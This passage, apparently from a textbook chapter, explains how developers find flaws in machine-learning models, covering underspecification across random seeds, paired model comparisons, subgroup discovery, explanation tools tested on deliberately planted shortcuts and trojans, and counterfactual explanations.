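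One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start and remains infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, and only this rate can be estimated from the early data. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both models fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 1.5%. More data from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them.

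D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in full-sized networks. They trained a model many times with different random seeds, checked that the resulting models scored similarly on ordinary held-out data, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs that are deliberately harder or different. If the models' scores diverged on a stress test, the training procedure had left that aspect of their behaviour to chance.

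In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Thirty copies of a larger, more accurate model showed the same problem. They averaged 86.2% on ordinary images with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the altered ones.

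The researchers also tested BERT, a language model from Google. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each version to a task 20 times, which gave 100 models. One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then changed the pronoun's gender in sentences about people's occupations and measured how much this changed the models' answers. The correlation between these changes and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so some relied much more on gender stereotypes than others. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model did not need the stereotypes to do the task well.

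Medical models showed similar differences. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from a skin-disease classifier was weaker. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising.

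In the last medical example, 15 networks predicted kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and became more variable. Two networks that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day performed just as well on ordinary data, which suggests that the others did not need it.

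Retraining with several seeds can help a developer identify the cause of a failure. If every copy fails in the same way, the data probably favor a shortcut and she will have to change them. If only some copies fail, the data allow a better solution and she may be able to select a copy that has learned it. But in D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, scores on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so the best copy on one test may be mediocre on another. She also needs fresh data to confirm her choice.

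The seed also matters for newer networks than the ones in that study. Kheiri and colleagues trained a more recent version of ResNet-50 five times and tested it on data from a source absent from training. Its error rate on one cancer type averaged 51%, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

### Comparing two models on the same items

In an A/B comparison, the developer runs two models on the same held-out items and looks at where their answers differ. Suppose an old model is right on 92% of 10,000 chest X-rays and a new one is right on 93%, and that the new model corrects 400 of the old one's errors but makes 300 new ones.

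| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,900 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 400 | 400 |

McNemar's test checks whether a difference in accuracy this large could easily be chance. It ignores the 9,300 items on which both models are right or both are wrong, because those items cannot favour either model. If the models were equally accurate in general, each of the other 700 items would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. With b fixes and c new errors, the test statistic is

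χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (400 − 300)² / 700 ≈ 14.3

If the models were equally accurate, a value at least this large would occur about once in 6,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. If the developer had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of patients, she would have calculated a probability of about 1 in 140, because that method ignores how often the models agree.

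The test supports the claim that this new model is more accurate than this old one on patients like these. It does not show that the new training method is better, since another seed might have given a different result. The seed may also have caused some of the 300 new errors. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 models trained with different seeds had almost identical accuracy but gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images. A useful control is to retrain the old model with a new seed and count how many new errors appear.

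### Finding what the new errors have in common

The developer can start with what she knows about each image. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 X-rays come from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move, and 180 of the 300 new errors are on these images.

| X-rays | Number | Old errors | Fixed | New errors | Accuracy, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 92% → 76% |
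| Other | 9,000 | 720 | 380 | 120 | 92% → 94.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 400 | 300 | 92% → 93% |

The new model scores higher overall but 16 points lower on portable images. Releasing it would improve care for most patients but worsen it for the sickest.

Explanations can suggest why the 180 new errors occur, so the developer computes heatmaps for them with both models. If the new model's heatmaps concentrate on the word "portable" printed in the corner and the old model's do not, the new model may be using the word as a sign of disease. If the records did not include the type of machine, clustering the heatmaps of all 300 errors might still reveal the printed word.

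She can test this suspicion by checking whether most of the 180 errors are healthy patients whom the new model classified as ill. If they are mostly ill patients whom it classified as healthy, the explanation is wrong. She should also repeat the comparison on new portable X-rays, because she formed the suspicion by searching these 300 errors, and any set of 300 errors is likely to have some feature in common by chance. Removing the printed word from the images would test the cause more directly.

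### Deliberately random and biased reference models

A model's score can be hard to interpret without knowing what a useless or badly biased model would score. Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava (2025), in *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)*, automatically generate both kinds of model for comparison. For a model that assesses loan applicants, one reference model answers at random. The other uses only a protected attribute such as age, and rates everyone in one group a good risk and everyone in another a bad risk.

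One measure of bias compares the model's outputs for each pair of groups using a statistical test at three confidence levels. It adds 1 if the groups differ at 95% confidence, 0.8 if they differ at 75% and 0.6 if they differ at 60%. With two groups, the score runs from 0 to 2.4. But chance alone produces a difference 5% of the time at the first level, 25% at the second and 40% at the third, so a random model would average about 0.5. Without a random model for comparison, a developer could mistake a score of 0.5 for mild bias. A high score does not prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in how often they repay loans.

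Zech and colleagues used another biased reference model, which ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It reached an AUC of 0.861 without using the images, which makes the trained network's 0.931 much less impressive. Researchers can also train a reference model on images with the relevant part, such as the lungs, removed. If it does well on held-out data, the rest of the image contains a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, such models nearly always fell close to an AUC of 0.5 on outside datasets, which suggests that their shortcuts did not transfer. But models trained on only the relevant part often fell close to 0.5 too, so poor transfer alone does not show that a model used a shortcut.

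### Offline comparisons, shadow tests and live A/B tests

All the comparisons so far are offline, meaning that the developer runs the models on stored data with known answers. In *Lecture 10*, on testing machine-learning systems, Tobin recommends limiting how much worse a new model may perform than the old one, overall and in each important group. He also recommends comparing the new model with a fixed older one. Otherwise, a series of small losses, each within the limit, could add up to a large one.

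In a shadow test, the new model runs on real incoming data alongside the old one, but nobody receives or acts on its answers. This can expose kinds of input missing from the stored data, as well as faults in the software around the model, such as an image pipeline that inverts colours. The correct answers usually arrive later, if at all, so at first the developer can measure only how often the models disagree on the same input. She can then have experts label those inputs.

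In a live A/B test, some users get the new model and others get the old one. A cautious version, called a canary release, gives the new model to perhaps 1% of users at first. Live tests can measure what offline tests cannot, such as whether doctors make better decisions with the new model, but any harm affects real people. Each user normally gets only one model's answer, so the developer has two separate groups and cannot use McNemar's test. The shadow test is the last of these steps that can find flaws before release.

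### Finding weak subgroups automatically

Comparing portable and other X-rays required a record of which machine took each image. When no such records exist, software can search for groups of examples on which the model makes many errors. For tables of data, tools such as Slice Finder search combinations of the existing columns. Photographs have no columns, so the software has to create them first.

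Barlow, which Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, introduced, takes its columns from a second network. The researchers trained this network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, because people find the internal features of such networks easier to recognise. For each class of image, such as purses, Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model under test makes an error. It then builds a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values that divides the images into groups. Two quantities decide whether a group C is worth reporting:

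error rate = errors in C / images in C

error coverage = errors in C / all errors

A group with a high error rate may contain only two images, so Barlow also requires the group to account for a substantial share of the errors. In one evaluation, the researchers looked for groups that had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above average and accounted for at least 20% of the errors.

The model they tested, another ResNet-50, misclassified 30.9% of purses. Barlow found that the error rate was 41.8% when a certain feature was weak, and that these images accounted for 64% of the errors. Heatmaps and exaggerated versions of the images indicated that the feature was a buckle. These figures imply that purses with a weak buckle feature made up about 47% of the images and that the error rate for the rest was about 21%, so the model was wrong about twice as often on purses without a clear buckle.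 Similarly, its error rate on monasteries was 25 points above average when there was no greenery.

These links between features and errors are correlations. The buckle feature comes from the second network, and the model under test may not use buckles at all. Perhaps it fails on purses without buckles because people photograph them from odd angles. Searching many features for the worst group will also turn up some groups that look bad by chance, so the developer should measure the error rate again on new images. Engineers have tried Barlow in a user study, but people being able to interpret the groups doesn't show that the groups are real.

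The most serious limitation is that Singla and colleagues searched for errors in the training images. The model had already learned from those images, and its mistakes on new ones may follow a different pattern. They used the training set because it had about 1,300 images per class, which gave them enough errors to divide into groups. The standard validation set had only 50 images per class, so an error rate of 31% would leave about 15 errors.

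Rare groups are easy to miss. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% and gets every item wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data. That group accounts for only 12.5% of the errors, so a search limited to groups with at least 20% of the errors would discard it. Lowering the threshold helps only if the held-out data contain enough of these cases. A condition that affects one patient in 5,000 would appear about twice in 10,000 X-rays, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. No search can find a weakness in a group that is missing from the data, so the developer has to collect or create those cases.

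## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

When an explanation tool suggests that a working model relies on a shortcut, it is hard to check whether the tool is right, because nobody has a full list of what the model relies on. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw, so that they know what a good tool should find. For example, they might add a hospital tag to the training images of one class, train a network on them, and confirm that adding the tag to new images changes the network's answers. They can also train a network on images without the tag. If a tool reports that this second network relies on the tag, that is a false alarm.

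### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and compared the heatmaps from 15 attribution methods.

For the first bug, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it skies and forests with no animals, and it gave the answer that went with the background 97% of the time. They then scored each heatmap by its structural similarity to an ideal one that put all the importance on the background. This score is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. Most of the heatmaps did reveal the problem. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. With a more lenient ideal, which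 allowed for the pattern each method produces on the background alone, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

The methods did worse on the other bugs. In one test, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. The heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like the one from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This would make sense if heatmaps mainly show where the animal is, which is the same whichever label the image has.

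In another test, the researchers overwrote the layers of a trained network with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The network's answers became useless, but the heatmaps from several methods hardly changed while only the upper layers were random. One such method was guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only positive contributions. Its heatmaps evidently depend very little on what the upper layers have learned, so they can't reveal a fault there.

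Finally, the researchers gave networks the wrong kind of input, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. With the plain gradient, this network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing. But the pixel rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.001. A developer who looked only at the heatmaps could easily miss this difference.

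### Known flaws, unknown flaws and false alarms

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the developer doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

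They used the spurious score to select clear cases, counting models above 0.85 as flawed and models below 0.1 as normal.

The researchers then used structural similarity to make these comparisons:

- **Known flaw:** They compared a flawed model's heatmap for an image containing the signal with a mask covering only the signal. A high value means that the method points to the right place.
- **Unknown flaw:** They compared heatmaps from a flawed and a normal model for the same image without the signal. A high value means that the flawed model looks normal.
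- **False alarm:** They compared heatmaps from a normal and a flawed model for the same image with the signal. A high value means that the normal model looks flawed. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap directly with the mask.

Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the averages for bone age. SmoothGrad, in the second column, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

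| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known flaw | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown flaw | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model against mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known flaw | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown flaw | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
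| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods pointed to the tag fairly well and to the blur hardly at all. A heatmap shows locations, which suits a tag in one corner. A blur covers the whole background, and even a heatmap that highlighted the background correctly would not tell the developer that its sharpness was what mattered. (The exact figures for blur deserve some caution, because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 under a label that the paper does not define.)

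The false alarms are more troubling. With the plain gradient, the normal models' heatmaps matched the tag mask at 0.56, not far below the flawed models' 0.65. In the dog task, the normal models scored higher than the flawed ones, 0.76 to 0.71, so a developer could not have used that match to tell them apart. Guided backpropagation was the best at pointing to a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm values. The 2020 experiment suggests this is because a method that depends little on the network's upper layers will probably highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

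The results for unknown flaws are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no useful warning when the developer has only images without the signal. Yet three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so the flawed and normal models produced rather different heatmaps. This difference may not help much in practice, because the developer usually has no normal model for comparison and nothing in the heatmap points to a missing tag. To judge the scores, we would need to know how similar the heatmaps are for two normal models with different random seeds.

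### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept method called TCAV. For the bone-age task, a radiologist marked the finger joints, the wrist and other parts that doctors examine. When the researchers supplied the planted signal as a concept, TCAV distinguished flawed from normal models for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal models for any signal. A developer who checked only that the model responded to joints and wrists would therefore have missed the flaw. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

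One possible remedy is to let software propose the concepts. A method called ACE does this by cutting images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images that Adebayo and colleagues tried, and it didn't work for the stripes and the blur.

The last family of tools ranks training images by their influence on the model's result for a test image. When the test image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images for a flawed model also contained it, even for the blur. So the method can detect even a diffuse shortcut if the test image contains it. However, a standard quality check could be falsely reassuring. It measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, and the flawed models scored better on it than the normal ones. This is expected because almost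 every training image with the signal came from one class.

### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. When they tested the known-flaw measure on artificial heatmaps, perfect ones scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. In the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, random images had almost no similarity, so a score's meaning seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the heatmaps.

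Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a trained classifier. It receives one explanation and has to decide whether it came from a flawed or a normal model. If the two kinds of model produce identical explanations, the classifier can do no better than guess and will be right 50% of the time. There is also a theoretical link to the amount of information in the explanations. With equal numbers of each kind, the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach, measured in bits, is

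lowest loss = 1 − D(flawed, normal)

Here D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the explanations from the two kinds of model have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. Real classifiers rarely come close enough to the lowest possible loss to give a useful estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The planted signals were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, using new images. One dataset had flat shapes and the other had three-dimensional scenes.

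| Dataset and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, heatmaps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Flat shapes, influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Flat shapes, concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, heatmaps | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3D shapes, influential training images | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3D shapes, concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

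Every result was better than guessing. From heatmaps of the 3D shapes, the classifier detected the flaw almost every time, even when the signal was noise spread over the whole image. It was right on at least 98% of these heatmaps even when the images lacked the signal and belonged to classes it had never accompanied, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a flaw in them. They suggest that a shortcut can also change the features a network learns for unrelated classes.

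This is compatible with what Adebayo and colleagues found, because a heatmap can contain evidence of a flaw that the person looking at it cannot recognise. But the classifier had learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, half of them with exactly the flaw it was trained to detect. A developer has no such examples of an unknown shortcut. A classifier trained on models that use stripes might not recognise a model that uses blur. The classifier in this study may also be responding to other effects of training on altered images, and not to the model's reliance on the signal. To use the method before release, a developer would need evidence that such a classifier works on kinds of flaw that were absent from its training data.

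### Tools that generate revealing images

Heatmaps explain images the developer already has, so they can only reveal a shortcut that appears in one of those images. Feature-synthesis tools avoid this restriction by generating new images that push the network strongly towards a chosen answer. If the network associates a tag with "diseased", the generated images may contain something like a tag.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark for explanation tools by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present. Some triggers were small patches, some were changes to the style of the whole image, and others were ordinary objects. A tool succeeds if its output helps a person recognise the trigger. The researchers tested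 seven existing synthesis tools and then two new variants of the best one. They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the trigger. Although this is the easiest case for such methods, they still often failed to reveal the trigger.

### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

The method that Delzer and Bender used to cluster the heatmaps of a whole dataset is called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It starts by computing a heatmap for every image, often at reduced resolution, and then measures the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ as

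sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two heatmaps, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as that sum grows. With σ = 1, two heatmaps that both highlight a tag might have a squared difference of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.78. If a third highlights the lungs and has a squared difference of 8 from each of the first two, its similarity to them is 0.02. The software usually keeps each heatmap's similarities to its nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero.

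Next, it puts the similarities in a table S and computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every heatmap a short list of coordinates. If the heatmaps formed two groups with no links between them, all the heatmaps in a group would have identical coordinates. In real data the groups overlap somewhat, so an ordinary clustering algorithm has to separate them. Finally, a person looks at each group and decides whether it represents a sound way of reaching the answer.

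In one demonstration, half of the pictures of the digit 0 were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy divided the zeros into two clear groups, one that the network recognised by colour and another that it recognised by shape. The method can also use attributions from the network's deeper layers. This helps when two features occupy the same pixels, as the shape and colour of a digit do, because a deeper layer may represent them separately.

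### Where SpRAy struggled

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets. They made two versions of four datasets, one with a stronger shortcut and one with a weaker shortcut. The stronger shortcut matched the answer 98% of the time in both classes. In the weaker version, one class contained equal numbers of images with and without the shortcut feature. They used the fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, unchanged.

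SpRAy gave no usable groups for four of the nine: both versions of the hair-colour task, where the shortcut was gender; the stronger version of the tissue task, where it was a colour cast; and one version of a smile-detection task, where it was the opacity of a watermark. A network can recognise gender from hairstyle, eyebrows, make-up, chin shape and other features, so its heatmaps may vary from face to face and fail to form a compact group. The watermark was always in the same corner, but some combinations of watermark and expression were so rare that they had only eight examples among 800 training images, which left little to form a cluster.

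On some of the other datasets, SpRAy worked only after a long search through network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and clustering algorithms. The researchers could recognize good groups because they knew the shortcut. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same groups.

Poor grouping can also spoil a repair. One method compares examples with and without the shortcut to locate it, then penalises the network for responding to it. On the follicle images, this raised average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct group labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. On the artificial squares with the stronger shortcut, however, the same method did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the correct ones (79.6%).

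Delzer and Bender think such reversals occurred because the validation sets had only two images in each minority group. They used these sets to choose the settings for most of the repairs, and two images are too few to rank models reliably. Suppose one version of a model is right on 80% of a minority group and another on 60%. On two images, the better version scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse version scores higher 15% of the time. A developer who compares dozens of settings this way will often choose one that did well by chance.

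The uncorrected tissue classifier shows how misleading such a small sample can be. Of the 200 validation images, it misclassified only two, which were the only two images in one minority group. It classified both images in the other minority group correctly, so its average accuracy over the four groups was 75%. On the test set, with 1,700 images in each group, the average was 55.3%.

### Naming shortcuts in sound

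In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built a tool that describes suspected shortcuts in words. It divides a recording into 100-millisecond segments, silences different combinations of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It uses these changes to estimate which segments matter most, and keeps roughly the top 10%. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. A language model condenses each model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five recurring sounds per class, and the tool keeps the sounds shared by at least three of the six models.

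The researchers planted shortcuts by choosing which recordings to train on. In one classifier's training data, every example of applause also contained laughter, while in a matching clean classifier's data, none did. They made four more pairs of classifiers this way and tested each shortcut-trained classifier on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The scores below are recall, which here means the average of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected.

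| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | What the tool named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No clock |

Recall fell significantly for the first four pairs, so those classifiers had learned their shortcuts. The tool identified three of these shortcuts clearly, but its description of the fourth, wind, was too vague to recognize without listening to the recordings. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on the clock, and the tool correctly left it out.

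Bolaños and colleagues also point out that the accompanying sounds never appeared in the tool's lists for the clean classifiers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the clean datasets did not contain those sounds. The dog classifier is a better control, since its recordings did contain clocks, but it is only one case. The language models also mistakenly described applause as an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched bark as sneezing, so a developer would need to listen to the segments before acting on such a list.

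### Several patterns in one vision model

An average heatmap for a dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. To separate them, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compared three networks on each image. The first was the network under test. The second did the same task but was trained on data in which the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, was not correlated with the answer. The third predicted the attribute.

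The software divides each image into a grid and ranks the cells by their attribution scores for each network, which gives three lists: u for the network under test, w for the balanced network and v for the attribute network. It removes from u and v whatever a straight-line fit on w can predict, and computes the correlation between the remainders:

shortcut alignment = corr(u after removing w, v after removing w)

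A high value means that the tested network and the attribute network both rank the same regions higher or lower than expected, given the balanced network. The contributions of each cell to the correlation form a map. The software combines this map with a similar one for the proper task and sorts the results into eight recurring patterns.

The researchers planted correlations in five datasets. The training data for detecting fluid around the lungs, for example, included 4,500 X-rays of women with the condition and 4,500 of men without it, but only 500 of women without it and 500 of men with it. The shortcut patterns concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs.

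To see whether the patterns could help an auditor, the researchers measured the error rate for each pattern on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and type of network. Random selection would have found 20%. However, when they retrained the networks, only 26% to 53% of the selected images were the same.

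Diffuse shortcuts were a problem here too. In the tissue and skin datasets, an image's colour, staining or resolution can reveal its source, and weakening the network's response in the suspected regions did not reliably reduce the performance gap between its best and worst groups.

The method also requires the developer to name the attribute beforehand and collect enough balanced data to train the second network. In these experiments the balanced networks had smaller gaps between groups than the networks under test, so a developer with that much balanced data might do better to release the balanced network. Achara and colleagues suggest first using a tool that searches for weak subgroups to propose attributes, then testing those attributes one at a time.

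### How natural flaws differ

Researchers usually plant flaws strong enough to leave no doubt about what an explanation tool should find, but natural shortcuts can be weaker. Only one dataset in Delzer and Bender's study, a set of follicle images, had a correlation they had not created or strengthened. The task was to judge a follicle's maturity, and the shortcut was its size. About 18% of the images didn't fit the correlation, compared with 2% in the stronger planted versions. The network still classified fewer than half of the test images correctly in the group where it did worst.

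The difference also affected which repairs worked. Retraining only the network's last layer barely helped on the squares with the stronger planted shortcut. On the squares with the weaker one, it raised average group accuracy from 68.1% to 73.9%, the smallest gain of any method. On the follicles, it raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the best method's 83.9%. The follicle data provided 372 balanced images for this retraining, while each version of the squares provided 32. A ranking of methods based on one kind of planted flaw may therefore not hold for a developer's own data.

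Researchers also tend to plant flaws that they can describe and locate. Adebayo and colleagues chose signals confined to particular parts of the image because this made it easy to specify a correct heatmap. The hospital cues in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays were spread over most of the image, so no simple mask would have captured them. When Adebayo and colleagues call a model normal, they have ruled out reliance on only three signals, and the model could still use others.

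In the audio study, the tool reported something that nobody had planted. It listed crowd noise for the clean applause classifier, and 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds. Bolaños and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool can find unexpected shortcuts. But the classifier could also have ignored the crowd while the tool described a sound that often accompanies applause. The researchers knew the right answer for laughter because they had controlled it, but for crowd noise they would need a new test on applause with and without a crowd.

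Developers also can't use these experiments to estimate what share of a tool's warnings will be correct in ordinary use, because researchers decide how many of the models have the flaw. Suppose a tool detects 90% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 20% of normal ones. If half the models are flawed, as in Cardozo and colleagues' experiment, about 82% of its warnings are correct. If only one model in 20 is flawed, the same tool, with the same detection and false alarm rates, is correct in about 19% of its warnings.

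## Experiments that change one part of an input

Running the applause classifier on the same recording with and without the crowd would be a counterfactual probe, because the developer chooses what to change. A counterfactual explanation uses software to search for the change.

### Searching for a small change

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write the search as an optimisation problem. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model. The search keeps the model f fixed and adjusts the input. Starting from an input x and a target output y′, it looks for a new input x′ that solves

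min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the new output is from the target, and d measures how far the new input is from the old one. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between feature k and its median in the data. Dividing by it means that a feature which varies widely can change by more at the same cost. Adding up absolute differences also favours changes to only a few features, which are easier to read.

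Suppose a bank uses this simple model, with income in thousands:

score = 0.30 + 0.01 × income − 0.10 × open loans + 0.05 × north

Here "north" is 1 for a northern postcode and 0 for a southern one, and the bank approves scores of at least 0.50. A southern applicant who earns 30,000 and has two open loans scores 0.40. The applicant could reach 0.50 by earning 10,000 more or by having one loan fewer. If the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for income and 1 for loans, both changes are at a distance of 1. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the nearest counterfactual need not be unique. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and suggest reporting several of the solutions. That helps here because a developer who saw only one would learn about income or loans but not both.

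Neither solution includes the postcode, although the model uses it. Changing the postcode adds 0.05 to the score. If that change counts as a distance of 1, 5,000 more income adds the same amount at half the distance, so the nearest counterfactual for a refused southern applicant will never include the postcode. A feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still affect the model's score.

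Wachter and colleagues studied a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam score, earlier grade average and race. For each student, they looked for a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that would give an average prediction. One black student's exam score would have had to rise from 28.0 to 33.5, and the student's race would have had to change to white. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, even though the same network made the predictions.

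If the nearest counterfactual includes a change of race, the prediction depends on race, because otherwise the other changes alone would have given a nearer counterfactual. This reasoning holds only for the nearest one. Freiesleben gives the example of a counterfactual that is merely close and includes an irrelevant change of gender, which would look like a cause of the decision. Practical searches can return a counterfactual that is not the nearest, so a developer should undo each change separately and check whether the output changes back.

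For text, a developer can ask a language model to write the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it to try to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to name its reasons before editing brought the edits closer to the evidence that people had marked as relevant, but made them less likely to change the answer. An edit that looks sensible may therefore leave the answer unchanged, so the developer has to run the model on the edited text to check.

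### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The same optimisation can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial change a counterfactual "by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent, but think they differ in meaning because people can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in thousands of pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive conditions under which common search methods for the two are equivalent, and limits on how much their solutions can differ when those conditions don't hold.

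Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different kinds of object, because only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A classifier of handwritten digits that was always right would have no adversarial examples, but a search could still produce a counterfactual by turning a 3 into a similar-looking 9.

This seems the more useful distinction for a developer because it tells her whether she has found a fault. If a loan applicant would be approved with a higher salary, the model may be working properly. In Freiesleben's other example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Her ability to repay has not changed, so the model must be wrong about one of the two applications. Likewise, if removing the hospital tag changes the diagnosis, the developer knows that one of the diagnoses is wrong without finding out whether the patient is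 ill.

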